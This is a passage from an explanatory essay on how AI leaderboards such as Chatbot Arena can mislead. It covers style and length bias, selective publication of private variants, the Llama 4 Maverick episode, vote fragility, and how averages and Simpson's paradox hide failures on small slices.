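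These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. It won 76% to 81% of the crowd's votes and 83% to 89% of the experts'. Two judges who favoured it that often, but otherwise chose at random, would agree on roughly 67% to 75% of battles. This estimate is rough because it ignores ties. The experiment shows that the crowd and experts agree about which model is better overall. It is much weaker evidence that they agree about individual answers, and it didn't test pairs of models close in quality, which are the pairs a leaderboard is most needed to rank.

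The experts also gave GPT-4-Turbo a bigger lead than the crowd did. Against Llama 2, the crowd's win rate of 81.2% corresponds to 254 points on Arena's scale, and the first expert's 89.4% to 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between crowd and experts to voters' mistakes, including overlooked factual errors. Voters usually ask questions because they don't know the answers, and few will spend five minutes checking the answer they get.

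In July 2026 Arena published its own large check of factual accuracy. It extracted more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles and had AI search agents estimate whether each was true. By that estimate, about 87% were. Answers contained five claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. One of Arena's examples of a checkable claim concerns the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library for training neural networks. A voter who had never used the function would have to look it up.

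Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal", or nearly independent. When Arena gave factuality more weight, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose or stayed level, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. A long answer full of facts can win a vote because it seems thorough, even if it contains more mistakes than a short one.

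The correlation is weak partly because of how Arena defines factuality. An answer that makes no claims gets no penalty, so a model that often declines to answer can score well on factuality even though voters dislike such answers. Even so, a buyer shouldn't take a high Arena score as evidence of accuracy. Arena now offers a version of the ranking with a 25% weight on factuality, but visitors have to switch it on. Answer length, formatting and how developers test models before release can also influence the ranking.

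### Is one score per model enough?

Arena's predicted win rates are right only if one score per model is enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption using 1.8 million Arena votes cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

They expected it to fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same one. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic illustration in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener can judge between them only by their few differences, so the slightly better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. Taste plays a larger part when the recordings are of different pieces.

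Bakshi and colleagues therefore added a multiplier *k* to the formula, one for each kind of relationship between two models:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

For unrelated models *k* is 1. A *k* above 1 means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. They assigned every pair to a category before looking at any votes, since otherwise they could have found "special" pairs simply by searching for surprising results. With ties left out, they found:

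| Relationship | Multiplier *k* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

For example, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat the 8-billion one in 64.7% of their 7,797 direct votes that were not ties, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. On Arena's scale, the larger model leads by 105 points in the direct votes and 73 in the indirect results. With so many direct votes, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across all pairs, direct and indirect results agreed almost perfectly for unrelated models, while for related models the direct lead was larger, as expected.

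The size of the effect depends on how one counts ties. Related models tie in 43% to 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19 and the one for sizes fell from 1.26 to 1.10. Voters seem either to see no difference between near-copies or to see one and largely agree about it. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the effect was in the same direction but weaker, with a multiplier for versions of about 1.24 and a wide margin of error.

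Similar wording and formatting predicted one-sided votes better than similar meaning did. This fits the idea that voters compare near-copies on their few visible differences. But Arena's votes can't establish the cause, because voters may also differ in how much they value a trait that both related models share.

Correcting for family relationships barely changed the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 points, none moved by more than 8, and no two relatives swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so relatives have little influence on each other's scores. Ignoring family relationships matters more to someone deciding whether to replace a model with its newer version. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two relatives were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Predictions from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5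 percentage points off however many votes there were, so a developer who wants a precise answer has to compare the two versions directly.

### Voters who want different things

A stable ranking can still serve some voters badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* down to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, users' tastes are more mixed, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pairing, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from *a* to *f* both times.

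In the first population, 40% of users who try the top three models will find only the three they like least, while in the second, every user who does so will find their favourite. More votes would not reveal this difference, because Arena adds up votes for each pair of models and ignores who cast them.

The formula doesn't fit these results well. If *a* beats *b* 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60% of the time, one score per model implies that *a* beats *c* 69% of the time, but here it wins only 60%. A misfit like that can be a sign that voters disagree, but we can't tell from it which population is the real one.

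Haghtalab and colleagues propose judging a ranking by its local stability. The top *k* models are stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to all of them. In the first population, the top three are not stable because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, which exceeds the 33% limit.

To see whether this could happen on Arena, they simulated users from about 140,000 real votes. They took the 20 highest-scoring models and the 20 largest prompt categories. For each category, they created a group of users whose rankings clustered around that category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When users within a group were very similar, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the standard for its top four and top five. With more variety within the groups, it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variety it met the standard. Their own ranking methods met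 the standard in every case.

The users were invented, so the simulation shows only that plausible disagreement among users could leave a sizeable group without a model it likes near the top. It doesn't measure how many of Arena's real users are in that position. It also makes the strong assumption that each prompt category represents a separate group of people, when one person may ask for both a poem and a bug fix.

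The proposed methods would also be hard to adopt. They need several comparisons from each user and choose each pair of models based on that user's earlier votes, whereas Arena picks pairs regardless of who is voting. A simpler remedy is to rank models separately for each category of prompt, which Arena already does for many categories. This helps users who know which category their work falls into, but it still averages over people who want different things from the same kind of prompt.

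## What besides the quality of answers can move an Arena ranking?

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many users thought Claude was clearly better. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the academic group that started the site, attributed part of this mismatch to how the answers were presented. When LMSYS adjusted the ranking for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh and Claude rose to fourth.

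### Length, formatting and tone

A visitor can see which answer is longer, and which has headings and lists, before reading either. The method that LMSYS introduced, called style control, adds such features to the Bradley-Terry fit as extra variables:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here *z*ₖ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and *γ*ₖ is how strongly that feature affects votes. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so a 20-token difference becomes 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60) but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020). It then rescaled these values to make the four features comparable.

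The fit can separate style from quality because a model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answer is the longer one, the length coefficient rises, and the models' own scores no longer include that advantage.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after this kind of rescaling, being one unit longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by *e*^0.249, or 1.28. That raises an even chance of winning to 56%, a gain of about 43 points on Arena's scale. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore probably comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

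Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are typically one unit longer. Style control subtracts 43 points for length, which leaves A with a lead of 27, or an expected win rate of 54%. Adjustments of this size can move a model many places when scores are close. With style control, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

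*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues (April 2025), added emoji and tone to the list of features. A Gemini model labeled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the models to insult them for fun. These raw figures exaggerate the effect of tone, since cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. In a fit that also accounted for length and model, no tone had a coefficient even a fifth as large as length's, and emoji made almost no difference.

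### What style control cannot remove

Style control can take away credit that a model has earned. If the visitor with the biology question voted for the longer answer because its explanation was useful, the fit still attributes part of that win to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length alone.

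The correction can also be too weak, because it covers only the features that someone measured. For example, it doesn't adjust for a confident tone that hides an invented fact. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Adjusting for length would reduce the longer answer's advantage, but it wouldn't identify which answer contains the factual errors.

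LMArena found that style affected votes differently in search than in chat, so in August 2025 it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. A single coefficient for length averages over many kinds of request, so it will overcorrect for some and undercorrect for others.

### Position, company and speed

Since May 2026, Arena has used the same technique to correct for the two biases it found in battles converted from ordinary chats. One favours the answer on the left, and the other favours the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added one variable for each bias to the fit for its text, vision, search and document rankings, but gave no figures for the size of either bias in its announcement.

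The company bias is the more serious of the two. If Arena assigns sides at random, every model is on the left about half the time, so a preference for the left mostly adds noise. The company bias doesn't cancel out, because it helps developers whose models people already choose to chat with. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a model may continue a conversation more smoothly when a closely related model started it. Arena's correction removes that part too.

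Speed may also affect rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival voting leaderboard, lists loading time among the factors it controls for, alongside length and formatting.

### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer's choices before launch can also affect a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a language-model developer that competes on Arena. They began the study after Cohere's model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

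Singh and colleagues found that developers could test several unnamed variants of a model on Arena's visitors and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such variants on the main site, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers identified each unnamed model's developer by asking the model, so a few of these attributions may be wrong.

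Publishing only the best score inflates it even when all the variants are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,400, and chance moves each measured score to either 1,390 or 1,410 with equal probability. A single copy scores 1,400 on average. If the developer tests two copies and publishes the better result, the published score is 1,410 unless both copies were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time:

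$$0.75 \times 1{,}410 + 0.25 \times 1{,}390 = 1{,}405$$

With five copies, the average published score is 1,409, even though the model is no better, because the developer has had more chances to get a high score by luck.

Real measurement errors follow something closer to a bell curve. At 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of about 24 points corresponds to a standard error of about 12. At 3,000 votes the standard error is about 7. Identical variants would then produce roughly these gains:

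| Variants tested | Expected gain at 1,000 votes each | Expected gain at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 18 points | 11 points |
| 27 | 24 points | 14 points |
| 50 | 27 points | 16 points |

The gain from picking the best of several variants grows slowly with the number of variants and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. It fades as new votes come in after launch, but companies announce their rankings at launch, when it is greatest. If a model gained 24 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then collects 19,000 new ones, only about one of those points remains.

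Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the two results did not really differ. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer allowed to choose would have published the higher score, even though the difference was entirely luck.

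### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ in quality. Their main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for only ten. An earlier version of the simulation drew scores from a bell curve without simulating any votes. Arena pointed out in its technical reply to that version, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended entirely on the width chosen for the curve. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models and real data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a little below the rough figure of 16 in the table.

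Most of the gap between 11 and 50 comes from what each side counts. If one variant is better than the others, choosing it raises the score for a good reason, and Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. I think Arena is right as long as "better" means better for Arena's voters. A developer with 27 variants can search for the one that appeals most to these voters, while a developer who submits a single model has to guess what they will prefer. Their ranks then partly reflect how much each could test, which the leaderboard doesn't show.

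### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Meta said an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1,417 on Arena. That score put it in second place, but the Maverick that people could download was a different model.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers (Willison, 2025). LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the standard version to the site. The standard version ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

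The most likely cause of the gap is that Meta had tuned the experimental version to appeal to voters, and Meta may have learned what voters liked from the private tests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

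The experimental model fell only from second to fifth when style control adjusted for length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The tuning had either improved the answers in ways that voters had good reason to like or made them more appealing in ways that length and formatting don't capture. Tone was probably part of it, because Chen and colleagues found that the model fell further when they also controlled for sentiment.

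### Who gets the votes and the data

Every battle also gives developers a real prompt from a visitor, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of this data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. If the study's other 119 models were all proprietary, they averaged about 0.5% of the data each, compared with 0.4% for open-weight models and 0.2% for fully open ones. The imbalance between individual models is therefore smaller than the totals suggest, but a large company has many models on the site and can use the data from all of them.

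Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on Arena data by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena: none, 30% or 70%. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o choosing the winner in place of human voters. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively.

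Arena objects that ArenaHard differs from Arena, because its prompts are fixed and no people vote. So the experiment doesn't show that a model's Arena score would rise by the same amount, but it does make some benefit likely, since the prompts came from Arena and prompts there often recur. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Singh and colleagues also argue that the gain was specific to Arena, because accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. This is weak evidence, because MMLU mostly tests recall and a model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on it.

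Retiring models can distort the ranking too. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old results while visitors' requests change. The share of non-English prompts, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. When D retired before the second kind of task became common, B ranked higher than it should have, because the two were never compared on the tasks where D was stronger. The simulation used four invented models with extreme differences, so it shows how the distortion arises but gives little evidence of its size on the real site.

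### Arena's answer and its present rules

Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said any developer could test private variants if there was capacity, and large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests the published one had not made this clear.

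Arena also disputed the paper's estimate that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The gap comes mostly from different definitions, since adding the paper's open-weight and open-source shares gives 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score, cap the number of variants (at three at a time, for example), retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion, choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest, and list every retired model. Arena's rules of April 2026 meet some of these requests:

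| Criticism | Rule as of April 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Luck inflates the best of several scores | Arena labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release | The score can still be too high on launch day |
| Developers choose which scores to publish | Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately | Outsiders can't tell how many variants a developer tried |
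| The ranked model may differ from the released one | Arena lists only models that the public can use or soon will, and removes an early-release model if the final version differs | Little, if Arena can detect the difference |
| Private tests use up visitors' votes | At least 20% of battles are between public models only | Up to 80% may include a private model |
| Models disappear without notice | Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles | No rule requires equal treatment of open and proprietary models |

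Arena's rules deal well with the Maverick problem and fairly well with luck. Arena introduced the "preliminary" label in September 2025 and applies it to every model that was first tested anonymously. It had originally planned to use the label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Arena still allows selective publication. A developer can test ten variants, withdraw nine and announce the tenth. Fresh votes will measure the tenth accurately, but they won't show that the developer had ten attempts at pleasing voters while a competitor had one. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants learns more about what visitors ask. Publishing the number of variants beside each score would be a simple remedy and wouldn't require developers to reveal their unreleased models.

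### How few votes can change first place

Even with honest developers and careful voters, the order at the top can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model.

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models. They remove the votes that contribute most, refit the Bradley-Terry model, and check whether the order has changed. Refitting confirms every change they report, but the method can miss other sets of votes whose removal would also change the order.

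In a public collection of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two (0.003%) made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Both votes were upsets, in which second-placed GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset has a large effect because each vote's pull on a score depends on the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels nineteen wins.

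The percentage makes the finding sound more alarming than it is. Huang and colleagues chose the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The two models were also nearly tied, which confidence intervals are meant to show. In the same test on professional basketball results, removing only 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. However, Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the intervals left a single model in first place, yet removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. Confidence intervals describe the effect of chance but don't show whether a lead depends on a few strange votes.

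People could also vote deliberately to move a close ranking, which is one reason it matters that Arena filters for voters with statistically abnormal patterns.

The ranking on MT-bench, an older test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much harder to change. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the better questions probably explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, with GPT-4 first and Claude v1 second, and a ranking of a few models that are far apart is hard to change no matter who judges them. Arena ranks many leading models that are only a few points apart, and better voters alone would not widen those gaps.

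## How can one average hide a failure?

An average can hide a failure even if every answer key, test and vote is right. If a kind of task is rare in a benchmark, a model can do very badly on it with little effect on the average.

### The mean as a weighted sum

Divide a benchmark's *n* items into slices that don't overlap, such as the subjects of an exam. If slice *k* has *n*ₖ items and the model's accuracy on them is *a*ₖ, the mean over all items is

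$$\bar a = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

The weight *w*ₖ is the slice's share of the items. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) use the same weights in *The Flaw of Averages* and warn that a model can seem good at biology in general when it is good only at the branch that makes up most of the test.

If accuracy on a slice of weight *w* falls by *d* and nothing else changes, the mean falls by *w* × *d*. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on 1% of the items, its mean falls by one percentage point.

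The formula also shows how badly a model can do on one slice at a given average. A model with a mean of 90% got 10% of the items wrong, and those could be every item in a slice that makes up 10% of the benchmark. In a slice that makes up 20%, its accuracy must be at least 50%, because even if all the errors were in that slice, they would cover only half of it.

### A drop inside the margin of error

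Suppose a hospital is thinking of moving to a newer version of its model and tests both versions on 1,000 items, 30 of which are about drug doses. These invented results show a collapse on doses and no change elsewhere:

| Slice | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses (30 items) | 27 correct (90%) | 9 correct (30%) | −60 points |
| Everything else (970 items) | 873 correct (90%) | 873 correct (90%) | 0 |
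| All 1,000 items | 900 correct (90.0%) | 882 correct (88.2%) | −1.8 points |

The slice has a weight of 0.03, and 0.03 × 60 = 1.8.

A careful buyer would ask whether 1.8 points is more than chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a mean score is then

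$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar a(1-\bar a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0095$$

The 95% confidence interval for the old version's score extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, to each side, from 88.1% to 91.9%. The new version's 88.2% is inside that interval. A proper test of the difference between two separate scores is even less sensitive, requiring a gap of about 2.7 points, because both scores have errors. The buyer could reasonably conclude that the two versions are equally good, although the new one gets seven out of ten dose questions wrong.

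### Comparing the same items

The margin of 1.9 points accounts for chance in which questions ended up in the test. But both versions answered the same questions, so an easier or harder set would have moved both scores in the same direction. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using the difference between the two versions on each question.

If only the old version got *b* items right and only the new version got *c* items right, the standard error of the difference between their means is

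$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the hospital's test, *b* is 18 and *c* is 0, so the standard error is 0.42 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.0 to 2.6 points, which excludes zero. Items that both versions got right, or both got wrong, do not add to the noise.

Two versions of a real model rarely agree on every other item. Suppose that, outside the dose questions, the new version also got 40 items wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong. The mean still falls by 1.8 points, but *b* is now 58 and *c* is 40, and the margin of error grows to 1.9 points, so the paired comparison no longer detects the drop. This happens once there are more than about 33 such changes in each direction.

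That much disagreement is normal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. For models of similar ability that answered each question once, the paired standard error was usually about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the hospital could detect only drops of about 1.9 points or more, so it would narrowly miss this one.

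Much of the remaining noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and by 8 points with pairing. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

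A test with more questions can also detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in a paired comparison. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so under the same assumptions, detecting a 1.8-point drop would take about 2,700 questions.

Even when a paired comparison detects a decline, it shows only that the new version is worse on average. Someone has to look at the items whose results changed to learn that it is worse at drug doses.

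### Gains that cancel losses

A mean can also stay exactly the same while a slice collapses. Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 items are about summarising patient records, and the new version improves on them from 90% to 93%. That adds 18 correct answers, just as many as it loses on drug doses:

$$0.6 \times 3 = 0.03 \times 60 = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

Both versions now score 90.0%. Because the means do not differ, neither more questions of the same kinds nor a paired comparison of the means would help. The only clue in the item results is that at least 36 answers changed. As *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) points out, two models with identical totals may fail in entirely different places.

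Developers often work on the most common tasks, and a small improvement on those can offset a severe failure on a rare task when the scores are averaged. A hospital might gladly give up slightly better summaries to avoid wrong doses.

### Micro-averages and macro-averages

The mean used so far is a micro-average, in which every item counts equally. A macro-average is the mean of the slices' own scores, so every slice counts equally. The two can put the same models in opposite orders, as in this invented benchmark:

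| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (900 items) | 80% | 78% |
| Law (100 items) | 50% | 60% |
| Micro-average | 77.0% | 76.2% |
| Macro-average | 65.0% | 69.0% |

Model A has the higher micro-average because 90% of the items are about coding, while Model B has the higher macro-average because law counts for half. The right average depends on how the model will be used. A software company would want weights close to those of the micro-average, but someone whose work is half coding and half law would want the macro-average.

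The choice of average doesn't always change the ranking much. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 models on 100 genomics tasks and found that the two averages ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988, though the choice affected some models more than others.

People who quote a score often don't know which average it is. A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, once asked how its leaderboard calculated MMLU scores, noting that MMLU's original code appeared to weight subjects by their number of questions. A subject with the minimum of 100 questions makes up about 0.7% of the micro-average and 1.8% of the macro-average. If a model's accuracy on that subject fell from 90% to 30%, the micro-average would drop by 0.4 points and the macro-average by 1.1, which is still easy to overlook.

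A macro-average also depends on how the items are divided into slices. Suppose the invented benchmark split its coding items into nine programming languages with 100 items each, and Model A scored 80% on each language. Model A's macro-average would rise from 65% to 77%, even though its answers stayed the same.

Giving small slices more weight also makes the total noisier. The standard error is about 1.3 points for Model A's micro-average and about 2.6 points for its macro-average, because half of the macro-average comes from 100 law questions.

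### The same problem with votes

Suppose that on Arena, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B on 90% of prompts, but only 30% on the remaining 10%, which are in Polish. Ignoring ties, its overall win rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.57$$

Arena's formula converts a win rate *p* into a lead of 400 log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points:

| Prompts | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
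| Other languages (90%) | 60% | 70 points |
| Polish (10%) | 30% | −147 points |
| All prompts | 57% | 49 points |

A leaderboard based on these votes would put A 49 points ahead, although A would be 147 points behind among Polish speakers. Collecting more votes would not reveal the problem. Pairing would not reveal it either, because every vote already compares two answers to the same prompt.

### When Simpson's paradox can occur

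In all these examples, the new version or the leading model was worse on at least one slice. A model can even be better on every slice and still have the lower average. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates the paradox with numbers that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). The treatment looks better for both sexes, but overall half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recovered. This happened because men recovered more often than women with or without treatment, and most of the treated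 patients were women, while most of the untreated ones were men.

Simpson's paradox therefore requires the groups to have different weights. It can't reverse the mean accuracies of two models that answered the same items with the same weights. The difference between their means is

$$\bar a_A - \bar a_B = \sum_k w_k\,(a_{A,k} - a_{B,k})$$

If model A is more accurate than model B on every slice of a shared test, A also has the higher average, because the difference between their averages is a weighted sum of the differences on each slice, and every term is positive. This holds for both micro-averages and macro-averages. So if A has the lower average, it must be worse than B on at least one slice.

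The proof applies to plain means. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) warns that with some more complicated measures, a model can do better on the average of its per-sample scores but worse on the same measure computed over the whole dataset.

Votes can break the condition of equal weights, because models may face different prompts. Suppose A and B have never met, and each has 1,000 votes against model C:

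| Prompts | A's wins against C | B's wins against C |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 140 of 200 (70%) | 520 of 800 (65%) |
| Coding | 320 of 800 (40%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| All | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

A does better than B at both writing and coding, but most of A's votes come from coding prompts, where C is strong. On Arena's scale, A would score 91 points below B.

Arena's Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for which opponents a model faced, but not for what visitors asked. Models on the site at the same time should get a similar mix of prompts if Arena assigns prompts to them at random. The mixes are more likely to differ when one of the models has been retired.

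Dropping failed runs has the same effect on a repair benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 300 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. Model A resolves 270 of the easy tasks (90%) and 80 of the hard ones (40%), for a total of 70%. Model B resolves 255 of the easy tasks (85%), but it runs out of time on 120 of the hard ones. The evaluator leaves those out, and B resolves 28 of the remaining 80 (35%). Its reported score is

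$$\frac{255 + 28}{300 + 80} = 74.5\%$$

B now ranks above A despite being worse on both slices. If the evaluator had counted the unfinished runs as failures, B would have scored 56.6%. Results are sometimes missing for innocent reasons, such as the cost of running a large model, and *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) reports that missing results have become more common as benchmarks and models have grown. But two averages are safely comparable only if they cover the same items.

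A full reversal also requires the slices' success rates to overlap. If A's worst slice is better than B's best, no choice of weights can put B ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which random tables of numbers produced a reversal less than 3% of the time. But hard tasks are the most likely to time out, so missing results aren't random and tend to change the weights in a harmful direction.

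Pooling votes from different kinds of prompts can also shrink the gap between two models' Arena scores, because the scores are based on the logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose A is 200 points better than B on every kind of prompt. On half of the prompts, A leads C by 400 points and B leads C by 200. On the other half, A trails C by 200 and B trails C by 400. A wins about 57% of all its votes against C, and B wins about 43%. Based on those votes alone, A's lead over B is only 105 points.

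A and B faced the same mix of prompts, so their order is right, but the combined lead is smaller than the lead on any slice. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that even if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly true for each prompt, win rates averaged over many prompts no longer follow it.

### Why small slices are noisy

Publishing a score for every slice would reveal the hospital's problem with drug doses, but a score based on 30 items is very uncertain. If a model answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 79% to 101%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If it answers all 30 correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to make a mistake.

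These errors arise because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They argue that having many questions in total doesn't justify using the formula on slices, since each slice needs its own interval.

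For a single model's accuracy, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *â* is the observed accuracy and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a slice of 30 items it gives:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
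| 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
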